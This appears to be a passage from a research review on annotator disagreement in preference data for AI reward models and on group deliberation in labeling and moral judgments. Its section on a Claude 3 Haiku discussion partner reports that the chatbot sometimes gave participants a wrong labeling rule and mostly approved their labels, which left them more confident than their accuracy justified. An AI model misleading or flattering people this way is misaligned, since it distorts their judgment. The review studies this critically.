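Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been available only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators split on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not have seen the full extent of the disagreement.

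The researchers worked out a list of causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each. The table shows the more common causes as percentages of split pairs. The columns don't add up to 100 because a split could have several causes.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
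| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16 | 0 |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

More than three quarters of the disagreements between annotators involved matters such as style or an unclear request. At most a quarter arose partly because some annotators missed errors or thought them less serious than others did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

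The evidence for taste as a cause of disagreement is good but indirect. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and when one answer is longer, length is always a possible explanation. Their classifications agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). They also had no repeated judgments, so their list of causes has no category for annotators who waver. Judging by the small study that repeated comparisons of chatbot answers, some of these splits probably come from annotators contradicting themselves. The unclear requests resemble the kidney profiles that left out the children's ages.

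### Confident scores for split pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when annotators are divided about them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models often score such answers quite differently. They trained one model to predict the annotators' combined scores on HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most saw a tie. When annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the difference was 1.34, closer to that for a clear win than to that for a tie.

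Pooling every label instead of using majority labels didn't help. On MultiPref, pooling lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence from 79 to 67 percent on agreed pairs, and from 66 to 58 percent on ties. Conflicting labels usually shrink scores, and here they did so even for pairs that nobody disputed. The Bradley-Terry models were also tested on giving split pairs a smaller score difference than agreed pairs. They succeeded 44 to 49 percent of the time, whichever labels they had learned from, while guessing would succeed half the time. They probably did poorly because answers that divide people often differ a lot, for example in length, and any model that gives weight to length will score such answers far apart.

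The researchers had more success with models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, and learns from ties and from the strength and direction of each preference. It distinguished pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2. Both did better than guessing, but a developer using them to find contested pairs would still make many mistakes.

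Automated evaluation has the same weakness. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbots answered better. One such judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed about and 73 percent of those they agreed about. A chatbot can therefore lose points for asking what an unclear request means, or for refusing where some users want it to, even though people disagree about those choices.

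### Mixing helpful and harmless labels

Annotators' priorities are usually unknown, but the developer of HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset, assigned them. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the mixture. They tested the models on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer) and on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness.

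| Labels and scoring method | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Helpfulness choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful labels only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmless labels only | 4% | 50% |
| Mixed, single score | 25% | 68% |
| Mixed, average of a distribution | 32% | 66% |
| Mixed, low end of a distribution | 13% | 66% |

The single score for the mixture is a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. By the Borda theorem, it ranks answers by how often they win on average across both kinds of comparison, so a harmful answer can score higher than a refusal if it is helpful enough.

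Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each answer a distribution of possible scores. An answer gets a wide distribution if its comparisons come out less decisively than its average score would suggest. To measure how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain, the researchers calculated

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of average scores between answers}}{\text{variance of average scores between answers} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

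With bell-shaped distributions, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpful labels, 0.77 for the harmless ones and 0.53 for the mixture. With distributions that spread probability over a fixed list of scores, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values for the mixture were a sign that important information was missing from the data, even though neither model was given any information about the two instructions. But the values are useful only for comparing datasets under the same kind of model, since *r*² for the helpful labels alone was 0.89 with one kind and 0.63 with the other. We also can't tell from a low value whether people disagreed with each other or individuals wavered, because random errors widen the distributions too.

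The last row of the table shows the results of scoring each answer at the first percentile of its distribution, which penalizes answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. This more than halved the share of harmful answers that won, with no loss in predicting helpfulness. The rule gives great influence to whichever standard an answer fails, which makes sense when the failure is serious harm. But in matters of taste, it would also penalize an answer that most people liked if a few found it much too long. Developers who know which instruction produced each label can train two models and choose the trade-off openly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this information often doesn't exist.

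### Scores from named features

A distribution shows that people disagree about an answer, but not what they disagree about. Other researchers try to make the score itself readable with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. They hope that each nonzero number stands for one recognizable feature of the text.

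Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM this way. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, attached it to the middle layer of a language model, and used annotators' comparisons to learn one weight for each feature. The reward is then a weighted score:

$$\text{reward} = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where *z* is how strongly a feature is active and *w* is its weight. Another language model, GPT-4o, named the features after reading passages that activated them. Features for calculations and programming and for ethical considerations had positive weights, while those for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers rose and other scores hardly moved. On a standard test of reward models, SARM scored 73.6, compared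 with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, so the more readable form didn't cost accuracy.

SARM is still far from a short rule. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 65,536 features, and up to 192 of them are active for any one answer. The features' names can also be loose. The passages that activate the feature named "ethical considerations" include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also a polite invitation to ask more questions.

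How a conflict between annotators appears in SARM depends on whether it involves one feature or two. If some annotators care about useful code and others about avoiding harmful advice, each priority can have its own feature, and the weights show the trade-off. If annotators disagree about a single feature, their preferences cancel out. Suppose half of them add two points for a long answer and the other half subtract two. Each person then chooses the answer of their preferred length 88 percent of the time, but the pooled choices split evenly and the best weight for length is zero. Length would look irrelevant, even though it was the most common cause of splits in both datasets above.

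*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops such a feature even earlier, before fitting anything. It counts how often each feature is active in chosen answers and in rejected ones, then keeps the 128 features that most favor chosen answers and the 128 that most favor rejected ones. If numbered lists appear in 40 percent of both, the difference is zero and the program drops that feature. A small neural network then turns the language model's alignment with the directions of the remaining 256 features into a score.

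The choice of features made little difference to accuracy. On one safety dataset, SparseRM judged 94.4 percent of pairs correctly with the selected directions and 93.0 percent with random ones. On questions about common misconceptions, it scored 93.6 percent with the selected directions and 90.7 percent with random ones. A list of the selected features is therefore weak evidence of what the annotators wanted, since a model without them was almost as accurate.

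### Principles in words

Another approach is to describe the choices in sentences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows a language model each pair and the annotator's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It merges similar principles and has a language model apply each one to every pair. It then ranks the principles by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong. The best few form a "constitution", which a language model can use to judge new pairs.

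To test whether a constitution adds anything to a language model's existing habits, the researchers reversed every label in a dataset of ordinary preferences. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels. With a constitution based on 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 percent of the reversed labels it hadn't seen. A constitution didn't improve agreement with the original labels, because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. Good predictions on ordinary data therefore don't show that a constitution's principles are right.

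Subtracting wrong predictions from correct ones hides conflicts, as a single weight does. Findeis and colleagues made separate constitutions for two groups of annotators born in different regions. One group's 30 pairs suggested a preference for concise answers, while the other's 80 pairs often suggested one for detail. Each constitution predicted its own group's choices better than the other group's. If the researchers had pooled the groups and length had decided every choice, "Choose the shorter answer" would have been right 30 times and wrong 80 times, so the program would have discarded it. "Choose the more detailed answer" would have had the reverse record and probably headed the list. If the groups had been the same size, the program would have discarded both rules.

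Something similar happens in real data. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, the principle of choosing an overly long answer applied to 97 percent of pairs and matched 58 percent of the choices. The principle helps predict choices, but it contradicts the other 42 percent. The program already counts correct and incorrect predictions, so it could print both counts beside each principle to warn readers about such conflicts.

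Separate constitutions also need to be interpreted carefully. Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs from either group to test the principles on new choices, and they warn that different constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Someone could choose the one that best fits a prejudice about one of the groups.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) combine named features with a statistical test of each. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the difference between two answers and use logistic regression to measure how each resulting feature affects the choice. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One such concept was writing several paragraphs with headers.

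This method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those the annotators express. If answers often differ in length but length has no effect on the pooled choices, length can still appear among the features the dataset can measure. A researcher then knows to check whether annotators ignore length or disagree about it, which requires looking at each annotator's choices separately.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to stop less common reasons for preferring an answer from disappearing during training. They argue that a single label per pair favours the dominant reason, and that this bias grows when a chatbot is trained on its own answers over several rounds. They use GPT-4o to guess the reasons behind each choice from a fixed list, which includes clarity, conciseness and vividness. The chatbot is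 then instructed to follow these reasons in the same proportions when it answers new requests. If conciseness explained a fifth of the original choices, it will guide about a fifth of the new answers. However, GPT-4o is used to explain only why the chosen answer won, so if the training set contains majority labels, the method leaves out the reasons of the people who were outvoted.

### When a minority looks unreliable

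Several methods from 2026 estimate which labels to trust and give the others less influence. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the chatbot itself to the comparisons. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has a hidden true preference *T*: one answer, the other, or a tie. For each annotator *j*, a table *C* gives the chance of each possible label when the true preference is *t*. The probability of each true preference, given the labels *y*, is then

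$$P(T=t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where *π* is how common each true preference is overall. The program alternates between estimating the true preferences from the annotators' tables and estimating the tables from the true preferences. An annotator's reliability is the average chance of giving the true label. Finally, the program trains the chatbot on the estimated preferences, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

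This works well for finding careless annotators, but it can mistake annotators with a consistent minority preference for careless ones. Suppose five annotators judge pairs of answers and never see a tie. In half the pairs, the answers differ in length, and four annotators prefer the longer answer while the fifth prefers the shorter one. All five agree on the other half. The program takes the majority's choices as the truth, so the fifth annotator gets a reliability score of 0.5, the same as someone who tossed a coin for every pair.

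The method then also understates the disagreement. It measures agreement on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. With equal votes, a four-to-one split scores 0.28. When the program halves the weight of the fifth annotator, who disagreed, the same split scores 0.50, which gives the pair more influence on the chatbot.

Evenly divided groups lose influence in a different way, because the program drops ties before training. It classified 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under an ordinary vote. Huang and colleagues report that creative writing and subjective advice often get low weights, and they consider this a benefit because the chatbot learns from clearer signals. Their examples include a two-to-two split over ways to keep food warm. Although such pairs can't show which answer is right, they show that people want different things, and the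 method removes this information.

Huang and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that the hidden preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and only summarizes diverse annotations. That is a reasonable defense of using a summary, but it doesn't justify calling people unreliable and reducing their influence when they differ from the summary. The method improved a chatbot's win rate on a standard benchmark from 35.6 to 38.3 percent, but a language model judges that benchmark, and such judges tend to pick winners even where people are divided. On HelpSteer2, the researchers had no annotator identities and treated everyone listed in the same position as one annotator, so the reliability scores there may not describe any actual person.

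Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, need neither identities nor several labels per pair. They give each comparison its own weight *w*. If the model predicts the recorded choice with probability *p*, the weighted probability is

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

The program uses a label as given if its weight is 1, ignores it if the weight is ½ and reverses it if the weight is 0. It fits an ordinary model, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts and refitting the model. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

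In simulations where only clear-cut labels were wrong, the program flagged 95 percent of the wrong labels and less than 1 percent of the correct ones. On a language model with randomly flipped labels, it found only about 30 percent of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged had been correct. Even so, the resulting chatbot won 53 to 55 percent of comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels.

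Luo and colleagues assume that most comparisons are reliable and treat the rest as errors. They prove a limit on how well anyone can detect such errors from a single label. If people choose one answer 70 percent of the time, and reversed labels are as common as correct ones, even a program that knew the true preferences would misclassify 30 percent of labels. Errors that follow a pattern are harder still. When the simulated flips depended on a feature, their method's estimate of the preference direction was off by an average of 0.57 radians, hardly better than the 0.59 for ordinary DPO, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct.

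A minority with its own priorities produces the same kind of pattern. If 90 percent of annotators prefer detailed answers, the fitted model will contradict the labels of the other 10 percent, and those labels may be given a lower weight. If the program reversed them all, the corrected data would show that everyone prefers detail. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers created all the known errors by flipping labels and included no group with different priorities.

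Researchers could avoid much of this problem by measuring reliability against each person's own earlier answers. On the most evenly divided kidney pair, for example, participants agreed with the majority only slightly more often than chance, but most individuals' own answers were fairly consistent. To make the same comparison for chatbots, developers would have to record who gave each label and show some pairs to the same annotators twice.

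## Experiments with groups that judge together

A group that discusses a scenario and agrees on a verdict may make fewer mistakes than its members would alone. Its verdict is then a less noisy label for the same target rule, and the researcher only has to decide whether the improvement justifies the expense. But discussion can also change what people consider important, or lead some of them to accept a verdict they don't believe in. The group's labels then follow a different rule from its members' individual labels, and collecting more individual labels won't reproduce them.

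### Three retina specialists

Photographs of the eye are well suited to studying plain error correction, because a lesion is either present or absent. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to do this with about 1.67 million photographs that people had graded without discussion. For another 3,737 photographs (0.22 percent as many), three retina specialists first graded separately, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until all three agreed. The researchers used this smaller set for tuning, that is, to choose settings such as image resolution and network design.

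The specialists graded a set of test photographs in the same way. The table compares the grades they agreed on with the majority grades from before the discussion.

| Agreed grade | Photographs | Majority gave the same grade | Majority gave a lower grade | Majority gave a higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
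| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

Discussion changed only 6 percent of the majority grades, but 97 of the 113 changes raised the grade. Alone, the specialists found 74 to 82 percent of the cases they later agreed were moderate or worse, and their majority vote found 88 percent. The vote did much worse on mild disease, where it matched the agreed grade only half the time, so adding more independent graders might not have helped there.

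The main reason seems to be that early signs are tiny. Krause and colleagues also compared the agreed grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. Missed microaneurysms, which are small bulges in blood vessels, accounted for 36 percent of the differences, and marks that can look like disease, such as dust on the lens, accounted for another 20 percent.

These misses affected which model looked best. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in an image 299 pixels wide, but it fills about seven at 779 pixels. Krause and colleagues measured each model by the chance that it ranks a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, raising the resolution improved this figure from 0.952 to 0.984 when they tested against agreed grades, but by only about 1 percent against majority grades. A team with only majority grades might well have kept the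 lower resolution. When Dorner and Hardt advise spreading single labels over many test cases, they assume that wrong labels don't favor the worse model, but here the wrong labels made the better model's advantage look much smaller.

For moderate or worse disease, the final model scored 0.986 against the agreed grades, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. Not all of the improvement came from the 3,737 discussed photographs, because the final model also had more training data, a higher resolution and a newer design. Krause and colleagues tuned the model on agreed grades but didn't test training on them as well.

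Even in this medical example, the specialists revised their criteria as well as correcting oversights. Some of them had been referring patients with fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the center of the retina (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), but the group settled on one, as in the standard protocol. They also found that the official definitions were unclear about where moderate disease becomes severe, and agreeing on more precise wording resolved many disputes. The discussion therefore produced part of a readable rule without a program having to learn it. All three specialists said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

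The agreed grade could still be wrong. Nobody checked it against a more detailed scan, and the specialists discussed only photographs on which they differed, so a lesion that all three had missed remained undetected.

### Which disagreements people can talk through

Text-labeling tasks show more clearly when discussion works, because some questions have official answers and others depend on interpretation. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 people online to decide either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence expressed a certain relation, such as that a person had lived in a place. The researchers put people who had labeled the same text into groups of three with one dissenter. The members exchanged written arguments in two rounds, and each then chose a final label privately. They could also answer "irresolvable",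 so they didn't have to reach agreement.

On 25 sentences with official answers, people's labels became more accurate after discussion. Labels didn't improve measurably in a group of 24 people who only reconsidered their answers, or in a group of 26 who saw how others had voted but couldn't talk to them. These comparison groups were small, but the result suggests the arguments helped, not just the chance to reconsider.

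Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group blamed taste, the odds of agreement were about 88 percent lower than if nobody did. For vague definitions and contradictory evidence, the odds were about 77 percent lower. However, people gave these reasons after the discussion, so failing to agree may have made them more inclined to call the question a matter of taste.

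When a group recognized that a sentence lacked context, the label it agreed on was more likely to be right, perhaps because the instructions told people not to fill in gaps. In a kidney survey, for example, somebody might ask how old the children are. The agreed label was more likely to be wrong when members thought they lacked expertise.

Surprisingly, groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount reached agreement less often, and they were wrong more often when they did agree. Two people with opposite views were more likely to reach agreement than a group split two to one. In the groups split two to one, the dissenter gave in to the majority about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that their procedure discouraged groupthink, but the other half includes every group that stayed divided, so the result doesn't mean that dissenters persuaded the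 majority half the time.

The work had four stages of about 15 minutes, each with ten tasks, so a person working alone needed roughly a minute and a half per label. Three people who label a text and then discuss it in two rounds need about 13.5 minutes of combined work, or nine times as much. In the earlier break-even calculation, a group verdict was worth only three or four individual labels. Participants were paid six dollars for completing all four stages, which started an hour apart so that everybody could be online together. Many didn't come back, and the researchers had to discard 110 of 418 groups.

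### A language model as the discussion partner

Letting people argue with a program avoids the scheduling problem. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), 133 people each labeled one review and one sentence from the 2018 experiment. They then explained their reasoning to a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and could change their labels afterwards. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to ask questions and look for gaps in people's logic, but not to give its own opinion.

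| On sentences with official answers | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot (71 labels) | 53.5% | 64.8% |
| With other people, 2018 data (1,003 labels) | 47.2% | 48.9% |

The comparison that makes the chatbot look far more effective is unfair. The researchers didn't assign people at random to a chatbot or a human group, and the 2018 figures include some labels that people never discussed because they disagreed too little. The chatbot's advantage also rests on a net gain of eight correct labels, from 38 to 46. No group reconsidered its labels without chatting, so some of that gain might have come from taking a second look.

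Accuracy may also have risen without any improvement in people's reasoning. Most mistakes in this task consisted of finding a relation that the sentence didn't express, so an adviser who always pushed people toward answering "not expressed" would raise accuracy on these sentences. The chatbot sometimes pushed people that way by wrongly telling them that a relation counts only if the sentence states it outright. The researchers describe such cases as rare but acknowledge that they caused some people to switch labels.

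People also became more confident than their accuracy justified. They were "very sure" of 58 percent of all their labels before the conversation and 85 percent after it. About a third of their final labels on the sentences with official answers were wrong. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the person's label, and one participant compared the chatbot to an echo chamber. On the sarcasm task, which had no official answers, people changed only 6 percent of their labels.

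The chatbot saved waiting time but not much labor. People took an average of 15.4 minutes to label and discuss two texts, or nearly eight minutes per text, and received five dollars for the whole session. In the same eight minutes, a person working at the 2018 pace could have labeled five texts without discussing them. Those five labels may still be less useful than one discussed label if they are right only 53.5 percent of the time. By the (1 − 2*p*)² law, one label that is right 64.8 percent of the time is as useful as about 18 of these. But with only 71 labels, the true figure could be very different. The law also assumes random errors, whereas most of the errors here leaned the same way.

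### Group verdicts on moral dilemmas

Moral questions have no official answers to show whether a group has improved on its members, but researchers can compare what people say alone with what they say together. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit more people, for example by killing one person to save five. In this research, a *utilitarian* answer is one that accepts the sacrifice. Participants in groups of four or five first judged each case privately, then discussed it and gave a joint verdict, then judged it privately again. The study also included more realistic scenarios. Keshmirian's thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes two versions of the experiment, one face to face and one online.

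The joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the private judgments from both before and after the discussion, so the shift didn't last. Marginal Revolution (2021), a blog that reprinted the paper's highlights, includes the explanation that people consented to a verdict they didn't necessarily believe in. A label based on such a verdict records what the members would tolerate. If the target is their considered opinion, the private judgments from after the discussion are the better labels.

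Majority voting alone could make groups accept a sacrifice more often than individuals do, so we need to rule it out before concluding that groups reason differently. If 60 percent of people accept a sacrifice and groups of five follow their majority, about 68 percent of groups will accept it, although nobody has changed their mind. This would also explain why people's private judgments didn't change. It can't explain a utilitarian shift on dilemmas where most people reject the sacrifice, because following the majority would then make groups less utilitarian than individuals.

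Two other studies count against this explanation. *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020) found that minority influence significantly affected how utilitarian a group's verdict was, but majority influence did not. When members' initial views were far apart, differences between groups' verdicts came from what their minorities did. If this holds generally, a group's label may depend heavily on who the persistent dissenter is, and two groups with the same average opinion could give opposite labels.

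The other study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, separated three reasons why a group might accept a sacrifice more readily. Its members might care more about consequences, care less about moral norms, or be less reluctant to act in general. A yes to a standard dilemma could result from any of these, so the researchers used a statistical model to tell them apart. They found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but found no difference in sensitivity to norms or reluctance to act.

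This pattern is hard to explain as a reduction in random error. In a weighted score, fewer random errors make all the weights larger by the same factor. Suppose individuals give a weight of 1 to each extra life saved and −3 to breaking a norm, so they accept a sacrifice once it saves more than three extra lives. A group with the same priorities but fewer random errors might have weights of 2 and −6, and its cutoff would still be three lives. If only the weight on lives doubled, the cutoff would fall to one and a half. The study used a different kind of model, and failing to find a difference in norm sensitivity doesn't prove that there is none. Still, the result looks much more like a change in how groups weigh lives against norms than like a reduction in random error.

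The change may have an emotional cause. Keshmirian and colleagues found that groups felt less stressed than individuals after answering, and that talking reduced the unpleasant feelings that come with breaking a moral norm. This could mean that calmer people think more clearly, or that sharing responsibility makes it too easy to sacrifice somebody. The experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right, but a hospital that collects group judgments would have to choose between them.

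Simulating the discussion with language models wouldn't avoid the problem. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of models also become more utilitarian, but through a different mechanism. A simulated panel could therefore match human groups on the dilemmas someone had checked but differ from them on others.

### What people do when they see the votes

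Part of a group's effect on its members doesn't depend on arguments. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested this with 135 personal conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Munir and colleagues used. Each of 2,159 participants read two conflicts, said whether the person who posted each one was at fault, and rated their own confidence. Some then saw how the forum's users had voted, how certain each side had sounded, or both, while a control group saw neither. Finally, everyone answered again.

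Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the person kept the verdict and became more confident.

| What people saw | Weakened | Strengthened, where confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the votes were divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
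| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Learning that they were outnumbered had the largest effect on people's judgments. When people saw only the votes, 27 percent of minority judgments weakened, compared with 8 percent of majority judgments. A group that starts with a show of hands will therefore shift some members' judgments before anyone has given a reason. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, seeing others' votes without discussion didn't make labels measurably more accurate, so there is little reason to think such shifts remove errors.

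When people saw only how certain others were, certainty on either side drew them toward that side. When they also saw the votes, the certainty of people who agreed with them still made their judgments less likely to weaken, but their opponents' certainty no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist pressure, but the evidence is weaker for minorities than for majorities. Among people in the majority, 4 percent of judgments weakened when their side was at least as certain as the other, and 12 percent when it was less certain. For people in the minority, the figures were 18 and 20 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference.

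The study measured only immediate reactions. It counted a judgment as weakened even if the participant only lost confidence in it, so most of the weakened judgments may not have changed to a different label. The participants also didn't have to disagree with colleagues in person. Someone who has to contradict a senior doctor in the same room is probably under more pressure than someone looking at a chart of Reddit votes.

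### Working back to private views

If the pattern of influence in a group is stable, a program may be able to remove it. Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, assume that what a person supports in public is a weighted average of everyone's private preferences. If *u* lists the private preferences and *v* the public ones, then

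$$v = A\,u$$

where each row of the table *A* shows how much one person listens to each member of the group, including themselves.

Suppose a senior doctor privately prefers patient A by one point and a junior doctor prefers patient B by one point. In an illustration from Adachi and colleagues, an influential person gives their own view a weight of 0.9 and the other person's 0.1, while a follower gives the influential person's view 0.6 and their own 0.4. With these weights, the senior doctor's public preference for A is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the junior doctor's is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both vote for A, so their disagreement isn't recorded. But a program given the four weights can solve the two equations to recover the original preferences.

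Adachi and colleagues prove that no voting rule of the kind they consider can always do this from the public preferences alone, unless everybody privately has the same favorite. Under some pattern of influence, the rule will choose a different option. Their method therefore collects a public vote on every question and, for some questions, private votes as well, for example in one-to-one interviews. The differences between the public and private votes show who influences whom. In their analysis, the program learns the pattern of influence faster than it learns people's preferences, so after a while it can stop asking for private votes and correct the public ones instead. In ten test problems, including choosing a room temperature and planning a trip, the method generally did better than simplified versions of itself.

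The correction fails if influence is so strong that information disappears. If both doctors gave each other's views exactly as much weight as their own, their public preferences would both be zero, and it would be impossible to tell whether they held opposite views or were both indifferent. The method also treats all influence as distortion. When a colleague points out that a patient has young children, the listener's preference may change for a good reason, and the program would undo the change. Adachi and colleagues accept that some influence is helpful but leave that case for later work.

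They assume that a show of hands is easier to collect than a private interview. The opposite is true in an online survey, where respondents can judge a pair of patients alone in 15 seconds but need much longer to discuss it. But they point out that their method works equally well in reverse. A hospital ethics committee could judge a few dozen cases both privately and as a group, learn how its members influence one another, and then predict its joint verdicts from private votes. This would suit a committee with fixed members better than a survey of strangers, who have no stable pattern of influence to learn.

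### Combining cheap labels with joint verdicts

Joint verdicts are expensive, so researchers will usually want to combine them with individual labels. Krause and colleagues train on individual labels and use agreed ones for tuning and testing, which makes sense when individuals and groups are trying to find the same answer. With moral labels, the test is harder to interpret. If a rule learned from individuals matches only 80 percent of group verdicts, it may have been learned badly, or it may describe individuals perfectly while groups judge differently. Having some people also judge the test cases privately would show which explanation is right.

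A group can also discuss only the cases on which its members differ, as the eye specialists did. If three people judge each case and each gives the usual verdict 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, they will split on 27 percent of cases and can skip discussing the rest. Individual answers are also least stable on the disputed cases, so reaching agreement on those cases can remove the most random error.

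Sending only the hard cases to groups has a drawback for a readable rule, though, that it doesn't have for a neural network. The training set would contain individual verdicts on easy cases and group verdicts on hard ones. Suppose groups give more weight than individuals do to the years of life a patient stands to gain. A decision tree could then learn that years of life count for more when the two patients are otherwise evenly matched. A reader would mistake this for a moral principle, when it only reflects which cases went to a group. Having groups also discuss a random sample of easy cases would expose the problem and catch some of the mistakes that everybody makes.

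It is safer to keep the two kinds of label apart. Krause and colleagues did this with two sources of individual grades, one from eye-screening graders and one from ophthalmologists, by training the network to predict each separately. A weighted score can do something similar by giving group verdicts their own adjustment to each weight:

$$s = \sum_i (w_i + g\,d_i)\,x_i$$

In this formula, *x* is the difference between two patients on a feature, *w* is the weight individuals give it, and *g* is 1 for a group verdict and 0 for an individual one. The adjustments *d* describe what discussion changes. If they increase every weight by roughly the same factor, groups apply the same rule as individuals but more consistently, and the researcher can combine the labels and count group verdicts more heavily. If they change the ratios between weights, the researcher has found two rules and must choose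 one as the target. Most of the data for *w* can come from cheap individual labels, so the group verdicts are needed only to estimate the adjustments.

None of these experiments compared a readable rule learned from individual labels with one learned from joint verdicts at equal cost, so they don't show which would be better. A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to design. At the nine-to-one ratio estimated from Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, the 8,092 choices in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey would cost as much as about 900 verdicts from groups of three, or 32 for each of the 28 pairs. A researcher could fit the same kind of short tree or weighted score to the choices and to the verdicts, repeat this with different samples of people, and see which rule changes less. The researcher would also need to test both rules on new individual choices, new group verdicts and the private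 judgments people give after a discussion, because each rule has an advantage when the test labels come from the same source as its training labels.
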